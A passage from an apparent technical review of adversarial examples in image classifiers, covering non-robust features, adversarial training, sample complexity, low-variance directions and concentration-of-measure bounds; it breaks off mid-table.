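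Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such fragile but useful information. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on a standard image collection.
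2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. Perturb the image within a small budget so that the network classifies it as the target.
4. Give the perturbed image the target's label, train a new network only on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Perturbations to CIFAR-10 images were limited to a 2-norm of 0.5, or about 2.3 grey levels per value if spread evenly. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. The second collection, Restricted ImageNet, groups many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

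| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on unaltered Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet if the classes were equally common. The result for the next class is especially striking because the visible content was misleading. In CIFAR-10, for example, every training picture of a bird was labeled "cat". A network that learned the visible content would have called test birds "cat" too, but only 16.2% of its answers matched the shifted labels, while 43.7% matched the true ones.

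As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. The new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% when the target classes were random and 5.8% when each target was the next class. In the second case, 65.5% of its answers matched the shifted labels, so it had mostly learned the visible content. Small perturbations made with the adversarially trained network apparently carried little useful information about the target class.

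A second experiment tried to remove fragile features from the training data. For each CIFAR-10 image, the team took a random other image and changed it until both images produced similar activations in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the resulting images gave 85.4% accuracy on the standard test set and 48.2% under attacks with a 2-norm budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5% under the same attacks. The same training method can therefore produce a fairly robust or a very fragile network, depending on the data, although making the more robust data still required adversarial training.

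These results are evidence that overfitting alone doesn't explain adversarial examples. The perturbations in the relabelling experiment helped to classify new images, unlike the noise that Tanay and Griffin's fragile linear classifier had fitted in its training images. However, every image in a collection had the same number of inputs, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of dimension. A fragile feature could combine faint signals from thousands of pixels, as in the weak-feature model, or depend on a small local pattern.

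### Criticisms and rival accounts

A perturbation towards "cat" might also slightly strengthen visible, robust cat features. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* and, according to Ilyas and colleagues, found that it could produce a little test accuracy when the targets were random. The effect can't easily explain the results when the target was the next class, because each image's robust features then consistently pointed to the wrong label.

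Goh also questioned the definition of a fragile feature. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that a feature can qualify by combining a useful, robust signal with a useless, fragile one, in which case all its useful information is robust. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition allows this, but replied that their experiments rule it out as the whole explanation. If all fragile features were of this kind, an attacker would alter only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled images would learn nothing that helped it classify clean ones, but the networks in their experiments did.

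Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructing adversarial examples that exploit errors in one classifier rather than real properties of the data. These examples don't transfer to other networks, and training on them doesn't produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such examples exist. They claim that useful but fragile features are enough to make networks vulnerable, and that other causes can also contribute.

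They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation that perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features. In their own test, they trained five network designs on the images perturbed towards the next class. The original perturbations more often fooled the designs that reached higher accuracy on clean images. The weak-feature model directly implies transfer, since every accurate classifier uses the weak features and the same shift reverses all of those features.

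*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap. This explanation places the weakness in how the network stores information. It also has to account for the relabelling results, in which a network learned to classify clean images by training on perturbations made with another network.

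### Which weights adversarial training removes

Logistic regression shows exactly how training against an attacker changes the use of weak features. An example with margin m = y(w·x + b) has a loss of log(1 + e^(−m)). The worst perturbation within a max norm budget ε lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

Let q be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class of an attacked example. Raising a positive weight wᵢ slightly changes this example's loss at a rate of q(ε − yxᵢ). For a negative weight, the rate is −q(ε + yxᵢ). Moving a weight away from zero therefore lowers the average loss only if

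|average of q·yxᵢ| > ε × average of q.

This is the earlier rule for the average reduced margin, which drops inputs whose average yxᵢ is smaller than ε in absolute value, except that examples that are hard for the classifier get more weight. If the classes are equally common and all examples are equally hard, this average is half the difference between the two class means, so an input is kept only if its class means differ by more than 2ε. If ε is eight grey levels, a pixel's average brightness must differ by more than 16 levels between the classes.

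In the weak-feature model, each weak feature's class means differ by 2η. Adversarial logistic regression therefore keeps all the weak features when ε is below η and drops them all once ε reaches η. For the photograph, this threshold is about 0.39 grey levels. After dropping them, the classifier uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. The change is abrupt because the weak features are identical, whereas with real images the classifier would drop pixels gradually.

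An ordinary 1-norm penalty adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss and keeps an input when |average of q·yxᵢ| > λ, with q measured on unaltered examples. As the classifier becomes more confident, q shrinks, so a fixed λ removes increasingly informative inputs, while the adversarial threshold stays at ε in units of the input. Suppose q is 0.01 for every example and the average of yxᵢ is 0.3. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 keeps this input because 0.3 is larger than 0.25, but a penalty with λ = 0.005 removes it because 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, which is below 0.005.

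Tsipras and colleagues observed the predicted threshold in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only a few strongly correlated pixels. Under attack with ε = 0.2, accuracy on the training digits fell from 98.4% to 13.7% for the ordinary classifier and from 94.1% to 76.1% for the adversarially trained one. The published figures for test digits contain an error, since the accuracy listed for the adversarially trained classifier is higher under attack than without one. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.

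Under a 2-norm budget, adversarial training shrinks weights without setting them to zero. Ilyas and colleagues analysed this for two normally distributed classes with opposite means, using a simplified attack that becomes equivalent to the real one as n grows. Ordinary fitting gives each direction a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance s. Adversarial training replaces s with

s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4),

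where c grows with the budget. For c = 0.1, this lowers the weight of a direction with variance 1 by 16%, and that of a direction with variance 0.01 by 93%.

### How much data robust learning needs

Learning to ignore fragile patterns can also take more examples than learning to classify. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for a model in which each input is yθ plus independent normal noise, where y is the class label. The class pattern θ has n entries of typical size 1, and the noise's standard deviation σ is proportional to n^(1/4), so each input value becomes less informative as n grows.

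A linear classifier can be accurate after training on one example. Its weights are that example multiplied by its label, and it is right at least 99% of the time if σ is a small enough multiple of n^(1/4). But most of each weight is noise from the example. This noise largely cancels in the score of a new input, which is about n, but it adds up in the 1-norm of the weights, which is about σn. An attacker can therefore overturn most decisions once ε exceeds roughly 1/σ.

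Averaging N examples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√N. For a fixed ε, the attack fails once N is of order ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√n. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm needs almost as many examples, at least of order ε²√n / log n. Their proof uses one perturbation per class that works against every algorithm. The best estimate of θ is subtracted from the positive inputs and added to the negative ones, which makes the two classes look alike.

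The number of examples needed for accuracy under attack grows slowly with dimension. Suppose σ is set so that one example gives 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs, and ε = 0.25. A direct calculation shows that averaging needs about 4 examples to reach 99% accuracy under attack when n = 784, and about 14 when n = 150,528. Real tasks need far more data, even for accuracy on unaltered inputs, so these figures illustrate the trend but don't predict the size of a training set.

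In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, enough data leads to a classifier that is both accurate and robust, whereas in the weak-feature model the trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains however much data there is. Ilyas and colleagues also note that the Schmidt model doesn't account for the relabelling results, because its perturbed inputs can serve as training examples of the opposite class only if the attack is so strong that no robust classifier exists. They still expect robust learning to need more data, because it discards some of the useful information in each example.

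Experiments by Schmidt and colleagues support the claim that robust accuracy requires more training data than ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones.

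The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. If every input value is either +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is then enough for robust accuracy as well, although linear classifiers without the rounding step still need many more. Adding a similar step to networks greatly reduced the number of images they needed on the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

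## Sensitivity along directions the data hardly use

Training constrains a classifier only along directions in which the training images vary. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value in every image. A classifier can give one a large positive weight and the other an equally large negative weight with almost no effect on its decisions, because the pixels' contributions nearly cancel. But if an attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the second, both changes push the classifier's score in the same direction. Several researchers attribute adversarial examples to such directions. Unlike the weak but real features of the previous section, these directions may carry no information about the class.

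### Tilting a flat boundary

The nearest-centroid classifier assigns an input to the class whose average is closer. Its boundary passes midway between the two class averages, at right angles to the line joining them. Tanay and Griffin describe any other linear classifier by its deviation angle, the angle between its weight vector and that line. If its boundary also passes through the midpoint, the distance from each class average to the boundary is half the distance between the averages multiplied by the cosine of the deviation angle. This distance is largest at 0° and falls to zero at 90°.

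An example in two dimensions shows that the angle can grow with little effect on accuracy. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along a horizontal axis x and 0.001 along a vertical axis z. The classifier at first relies almost entirely on x, and its weight vector then turns towards z. For normally distributed data centred on the boundary, Tanay and Griffin calculate the share of decisions that change as

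(1/π) × [arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)],

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weight vector's angles from the x axis before and after the turn, and r is the standard deviation along z divided by the one along x. In their example, the angle goes from 9° to 81° and only 0.2% of decisions change. The table extends the calculation to larger angles and adds the distance to the boundary from the point x = 1, z = 0.

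| Angle of the weight vector | Decisions changed since 9° | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0% | 0.99 |
| 81° | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 89° | 1.8% | 0.017 |
| 89.9° | 17% | 0.0017 |

At 81°, an attacker can cross the boundary with a perturbation of length 0.16, almost all of it along z. That is more than 150 times the data's standard deviation in that direction. Ordinary inputs never go that far, so a test set doesn't reveal the weakness. If the data didn't vary along z at all, no angle below 90° would change any decision.

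### Regularisation and the tilt

The calculation shows that a classifier can tilt with little loss of accuracy, but not that training makes it tilt. To test this, Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation. With the heaviest penalty on large weights, the deviation angle was about 4°, and the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. With the lightest penalty, the angle was about 83° and the weights looked like random noise. A boundary through the midpoint between the class averages would be about eight times closer to them at 83° than at 4°.

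Error on new digits was lowest at an intermediate level. Up to that point, accuracy rose with the angle. Beyond it, the classifiers fitted the training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and their weights shifted towards directions in which digits vary little. The classifiers never used directions with no variation, which can't help fit the training data.

Regularisation prevented the tilt only when applied to the original pixel values. Tanay and Griffin also rescaled the data before training, in one case so that every pixel had the same variance. The resulting classifier misclassified 1.2% of new digits, but its deviation angle was about 86°. Rescaling enlarges directions of low variance, so the classifier can use them heavily without incurring a large penalty.

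Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have adversarial examples because they overfit through a nonlinear version of this tilt. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are evidence that overfitting isn't the whole explanation. But a network can also be sensitive in unused directions without overfitting, because its weights in those directions start out random.

### Networks trained on data in a subspace

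*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies training images that lie exactly in a linear subspace of the input space, leaving ℓ of the n directions unused. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training images, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace never changes. That part doesn't affect the network's response to images in the subspace, but it does affect the response to a perturbation that leaves the subspace.

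Their theorems cover networks with one hidden layer of m ReLUs, standard starting weights and fixed output weights. If k units are active at an input, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data has a 2-norm of at least

√(kℓ / 2mn),

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With half of the units active and nearly all directions unused, this is about 0.5. If the network stayed linear, a perturbation of length 2 would then be enough to cancel an output of 1, whatever the input dimension.

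A second theorem proves that an adversarial perturbation exists without assuming that the network stays linear. The length required is at most

8√2 × |output| × (m/k′) × √(n/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active units whose output weights oppose the current decision. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, up to its sign. It comes from adding the unchanged perpendicular parts of the first-layer weights, with signs set by the output weights.

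The factor √(n/ℓ) is 10 if 1% of the directions are unused, 1.4 if half are, and close to 1 if nearly all are. Once most directions are unused, adding more unused directions hardly reduces the perturbation's 2-norm, although the change per pixel still shrinks as 1/√n.

Images enlarged by copying pixels meet the subspace condition exactly. The CIFAR-10 images that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged to 256 pixels a side still varied in at most 3,072 directions, leaving more than 98% of the input directions unused. Random starting weights in those unused directions would make the gradient's 1-norm grow as √n, as it did in their ordinarily trained networks, but those networks were convolutional, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

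The existence theorem is also much weaker than the gradient estimate suggests. If a quarter of the units count towards k′ and nearly all directions are unused, the guaranteed length is about 45 times the output. By comparison, an MNIST digit whose values have a typical size of 1 has length 28. The proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²n), which allows about 200 hidden units for a 224 by 224 colour photograph and three for a digit. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

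Real images don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, though they come fairly close. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 directions account for 95% in MNIST. Training can still change the weights along the remaining directions, because the images vary a little there. Whether the result extends to data on curved surfaces is an open problem.

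### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the weakness comes from leftover starting weights, making those weights smaller should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that the perpendicular part of the gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), where β is the standard deviation of the starting weights. Lowering β from the standard 1/√n to 1/(n√2) limits this part of the gradient to at most 1/√n. To first order, an attacker then needs a perturbation about as long as the input to cancel an output of 1. For the photograph, this means dividing the usual starting weights by about 550.

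Weight decay has the same effect more gradually. A penalty on the 2-norm multiplies the unused part of each weight vector by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty, and the data do not offset this shrinkage. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, it takes about 63,000 steps to reach the same gradient bound for the photograph.

Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks with smaller starting weights on two datasets: random points on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions. They then attacked 200 points from each dataset. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights further made the network harder to fool with perturbations perpendicular to the data and with unrestricted ones. It had almost no effect on the network's vulnerability to perturbations within the data's subspace,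 so that vulnerability needs another explanation.

### Codimension

The codimension is the number of directions that lead away from the data, which equals n minus the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, varied the codimension while keeping the classification task the same. They placed two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension and trained networks on 1,000 points from each circle to tell the two apart. The networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose.

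A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, classified the same perturbed points almost perfectly. Moving an input along an unused direction adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest training point doesn't change. The extra directions that come with high codimension therefore help an attacker only if the classifier responds to them.

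Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also found that between 88% and 97% of perturbations, depending on the codimension, were within 10° of the directions perpendicular to the circle. This is weaker evidence for the role of unused directions than it seems. In codimension 1, the only perpendicular direction points along the radius, which also leads from one class to the other. In codimension 500, a random perturbation would be within 10° of the perpendicular directions more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 93% for the attacks.

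High codimension can also undermine adversarial training. Suppose training guarantees correct answers only inside a ball of radius ε around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a fixed number of points, these balls cover a vanishing share of the region within ε of the data surface as the codimension grows. One of their tests used two parallel square planes, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, with 450 training points. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover both planes completely, but by the theorem they fill at most 3.5% of the region within 1 unit of the planes in codimension 100, and at most 0.7% in codimension 500.

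Networks trained against perturbations of length 1 on this task still failed under shorter ones, and the length needed to fool them fell as the codimension rose. Using 14 times as many training points helped, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with the original 450 points. The volume argument alone can't predict such failures, because a network may also classify points outside the balls correctly. For example, a flat boundary halfway between the planes would resist every perturbation shorter than 1 in any codimension.

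### How widely a class region spreads

A different approach is to study the inputs that a network assigns to a class, most of which look nothing like natural images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a class region as the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. They sample this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passes 0.9.

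Their main measure of the region's dimension is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal axes, which are perpendicular directions of independent variation:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 1, 1 and 0.01 give 2.02, because the third direction contributes very little. Salvatore and colleagues also estimate dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. With so many dimensions and limited samples, however, this method gives only a lower bound.

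For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of a class region was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the class region and about 20 for the natural images. For an ordinary ImageNet network, with the threshold lowered to 0.8, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, gave similarly high values for meaningful descriptions and for a string of random letters.

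Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to it. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and their class regions were further from random starting images. In one of the most robust networks, some samples from the classes with the lowest ratios were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, whereas samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

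The correlation is partly built into the method. Random noise already has a participation ratio close to n. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the sampling stops almost where it started, and the samples keep the noise's high ratio. A high ratio and a short distance to the region are therefore both signs of the same sensitivity, and neither need cause the other.

The participation ratio also isn't a dimension in the strict sense. If a network's output is continuous, any image strictly inside a class region can change slightly in every direction without leaving it, so the region has the full dimension n, however robust the network is. Robust networks have regions that spread less evenly across those n dimensions. Moderate robustness doesn't require a low participation ratio, since one network with 43% accuracy under attack had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000.

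### Three quantities called dimension

Disagreements about whether high dimension causes adversarial examples often involve different quantities:

| Quantity | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | 3,072 | 150,528 | Image size |
| Dimension of the data, by participation ratio within a class | About 10 | About 20 | How natural images vary |
| Spread of an ordinary network's class region, by participation ratio | About 3,060 | Over 130,000 | Training and network design |

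Doubling an image's side length by copying pixels quadruples its input dimension, while the dimension of the data stays the same. Adversarial training changes neither dimension, but it can greatly reduce the spread of a class region. The theorem on unused directions requires the data to have a lower dimension than the input, so it doesn't apply to large images that vary in every direction.

The dimension of the data also depends on how one measures it. The participation ratio gives about 10 for a CIFAR-10 class, but capturing 95% of the variance in the whole dataset takes 216 directions. The remaining 5% may include weak but useful features.

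### Perturbations that stay within the data's directions

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, compared attacks along and away from the data on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and used it to estimate the directions in which natural images vary around each test image. They then ran PGD with every step confined either to those directions or to the perpendicular ones.

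Perturbations perpendicular to the data's directions were only slightly longer than unrestricted ones and looked like noise. Perturbations along the data's directions also fooled the networks, but they had to be much longer. On CIFAR-10, one of them shortened an aeroplane's wings and coloured it like a bird. On ImageNet, they were often still too small to notice because they spread over 150,528 values. The division between the two kinds of direction depends on the autoencoder, which may miss some directions of natural variation or include false ones.

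Shamir and colleagues propose that training first pulls the boundary close to the surface on which natural images lie, then bends it slightly to put each training image on the correct side. They use this to reinterpret the relabelling experiment. If the first network's boundary runs just below the cat images and just above those of the other class, its perturbations push the cat images down and the others up. A second network trained on the moved images with swapped labels would need nearly the same boundary, so it would classify the original images correctly. On this account, the perturbations need not contain any natural feature of the target class.

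Adversarial examples can occur even when the data leave almost no directions unused, so unused directions can't explain all of them. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks on an artificial dataset that, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe it, consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. At any point on a sphere, only one direction leads away from the surface and the other 499 run along it. The networks had very low error rates, but typical correctly classified points still had misclassified points close to them on the sphere.

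## Geometric arguments that apply to every classifier

Several theorems predict errors like those on the concentric spheres from the geometry of the input space. They depend only on how spread out the data are and how much of the space each label, or each model's errors, takes up. The proofs use neither gradients nor linearity, so they apply whether the classifier is a linear rule, a deep network or a person. They show that an adversarial example exists, but not how to find it.

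### Most of a sphere lies near any half of it

On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the points within 0.01 of the northern hemisphere are the hemisphere itself and a thin strip south of the equator, which together cover 50.5% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 150,528 dimensions, a hemisphere and a strip of the same width cover more than 99.9%.

The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n, or 0.0026. A point's height above or below the equator is one of these coordinates. Nearly all points therefore lie within a few multiples of 0.0026 of the equator, and a strip 0.01 wide contains almost the entire southern half.

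An isoperimetric inequality extends this result from hemispheres to sets of any shape. The oldest such inequality is that a ball has the smallest surface area of all solids with the same volume. On a sphere, any set that covers half the surface grows at least as much as a hemisphere when one adds every point within a given distance of it, even if the set is ragged or scattered in thousands of pieces.

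If a classifier labels half of the 150,528-dimensional unit sphere "cat" and the other half "dog", more than 99.9% of the "cat" points lie within 0.01 of a "dog" point, whatever the shape of the boundary. This follows from concentration of measure, which means that nearly every point on a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any set of non-negligible size.

### Errors on concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues designed their dataset so that this geometry would apply exactly. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, evenly spread, and the classifier has to tell the two spheres apart. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

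Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

This is the half-space formula for errors in Gaussian noise, with 1/√n in place of σ, but here it is an upper limit that holds for errors of any shape. The errors are furthest from the other points when they form a round cap, and in high dimensions even a small cap reaches almost to the equator.

For n = 500, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

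The experiments agreed with the theorem. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, so the true class never changes. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, it found none, though some may have existed.

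They also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. A network with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters followed nearly the same curve as one with a single hidden layer. These networks' errors were already about as far from typical points as geometry allows, so the networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

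The simplest design shows how a model can be almost perfect and still have errors nearby. Its boundary is the ellipsoid α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The model makes no errors if every coefficient α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the model made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so its score depends on the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards axes whose coefficients are too large. With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range, and the adversarial examples disappeared.

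This limit doesn't explain the weakness of digit classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues used the direction in which MNIST digits vary most to construct a set that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the others. An ordinary convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Its errors could have been about five times as far away without becoming rarer. Gilmer and colleagues also used a direction with little variation to construct a set that contains 0.01% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 0.084.

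### Error regions in other spaces

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument beyond spheres. Their theorem covers any space in which nearly all points are close to every set that has at least half of the probability. If a classifier on such a space has a constant error rate, such as 1%, an attacker can move almost every input into the error region with a small change.

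The proof applies concentration twice. Suppose the points within a distance *b* of the error region made up less than half of the space. The remaining points would then make up more than half, so if *b* is large enough, concentration implies that more than 99% of the space would lie within *b* of them. This is a contradiction, because the error region takes up 1% of the space and lies further than *b* from all of them. At least half of the space is therefore within *b* of the error region, and applying concentration again shows that nearly all of the space is close to it.

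In another setting, an input consists of n independent values, and an attacker may change a few of them by any amount. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that changing on the order of √n values is enough to cause errors. Shafahi and colleagues give a formula for uniformly random values. It implies that if a classifier gets 1% of all possible inputs wrong and n = 150,528, changing 1,500 values, or about 1%, can turn more than 99.99% of inputs into errors.

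Mahloujifar and colleagues count an altered input as an adversarial example only if the classifier's label is wrong for the altered input itself. By this definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples because it has no error region, as in the experiment with unlimited data.

### Images in a cube

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image is a point in an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the images of a class have a probability density that never exceeds a number U, and that the classifier gives this class's label to at most half of the cube. Take a random image of the class. The probability that it is misclassified, or that an input with another label lies within a 2-norm distance ε, is at least

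1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Their printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof gives π.

The proof starts from normally distributed vectors, for which a half-space is the set that grows least. It converts each normal value into a pixel value with the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the pixel values uniform and shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π) (about 2.5). A step of length 2 in the cube therefore corresponds to a step of at least five standard deviations among the normal vectors.

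With U = 1 and ε = 2, the bound is exp(−4π)/(4π), or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, so at most three images in ten million are both correctly classified and robust to every perturbation of 2-norm at most 2. A perturbation of 2-norm 2, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, changes each value by about 1.3 grey levels. The dimension doesn't appear in the bound, so for larger images the 2-norm stays the same and only the change per value shrinks, as in the theorems on random networks.

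If a class has a density of at most 1, it is spread evenly over the whole cube and its images are pure noise. At least half of them would be misclassified even without a perturbation, because the class's label covers at most half of the cube. A more sensible example is ten classes that each fill a tenth of the cube evenly. Their density is 10, and at most 2.8 in a million images are still safe.

Unlike Mahloujifar and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby input that gets a different label as an adversarial example, even if that label is correct. Their theorem therefore also covers perfect classifiers, for which it means that nearly every image lies close to a genuine member of another class.

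### Why the bound is weak under the max norm

The theorem limits the length of the perturbation but doesn't guarantee that it is spread evenly. For example, suppose a classifier uses only one pixel and labels the image "bright" if that pixel is lighter than mid-grey. Changing this pixel by at most half its range always flips the label, so a 2-norm of 0.5 is enough. But an attacker who may change every value by up to 8/255 can flip the label of only about 6% of uniformly random images, those in which this pixel is already close to mid-grey.

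A classifier that compares the average of all pixels with mid-grey also divides the cube in half, but uniformly random images with 150,528 values lie very close to its boundary, as in the earlier example with equal weights. Changing every value by one level therefore flips nearly every label. This shows that a region's volume doesn't determine how close it is to most images in the max norm. Whether many small changes add up depends on the region's shape, just as their effect on a linear score depends on whether the weights are dense or sparse.

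The formula for the cube gives the same guarantee for a max norm budget ε as for a 2-norm budget ε, but a max norm budget of 1 spans the whole pixel range. At 8/255, the guaranteed probability is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets really do grow this slowly, so this isn't a flaw in their proof. A tighter version of the bound helps when each class fills only a small part of the cube. For 1,000 classes that share the cube equally, it guarantees an adversarial example within 8/255 for just under a quarter of the images.

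### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a generator, which is more plausible than an even spread over a cube. The generator turns a latent vector of d independent, normally distributed numbers into an image. These numbers might control the lighting or the shape of an object. The generator must be smooth, meaning that moving the latent vector a distance t moves the image by at most L × t, where L is a constant.

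If no label covers more than half of the images, any classifier changes its label within a distance η for at least a share

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η² / (2L²))

of them. For η = 2L, this share is 83%. With the images scaled so that their typical length is √d, a perturbation of length 2L is small when d is large. For L = 1, it is 20% of an image's length if d = 100 and 2% if d = 10,000. The number of pixels doesn't enter the formula, so enlarging every image by copying pixels would change nothing.

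The altered image in this theorem is an output of the generator, so it looks like natural data. Fawzi and colleagues also show how to protect a classifier against perturbations that leave the set of natural images. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then classifies that image. Fooling it with an arbitrary perturbation takes at least half the distance needed when the altered image must also come from the generator. An accurate generator could therefore remove most of the weakness to perturbations that leave the set of natural images, but not the weakness to those that stay within it.

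The theorem may also explain transfer. If two classifiers disagree on only a small share δ of images, the guaranteed share of images for which a small perturbation fools one classifier falls by at most 2δ when the same perturbation must fool both.

### Whether class densities stay bounded

The bound for the cube is useful only if U doesn't grow too fast with n. Suppose a class fills a box whose sides are 90% as long as the cube's. With 150,528 dimensions, the box has a volume of 0.9^150,528, and the density inside it is about 10^6,888. The guarantee then applies only to perturbations with a 2-norm of at least about 71, or 47 grey levels per value. So even with this mild restriction on the images, the theorem can't explain invisible perturbations.

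Real images are far more restricted, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Shafahi and colleagues recognised this problem and noted that the density could even be infinite if images lie on a surface of lower dimension. In their enlarged digits, the density grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the added dimensions.

According to *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, several groups have estimated the concentration of real datasets. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this work used only small images and didn't vary the resolution. In June 2026, they estimated how the volume of a class changes with image size. For each class in their three datasets, they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the principal axes of variation, and computed

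λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The volume is therefore e^(−λn), and the geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ), compared with 1 for the cube. The table gives the average λ over the classes of each dataset.

| Dataset | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels | Typical side at 32 pixels | Typical side at 96 pixels |
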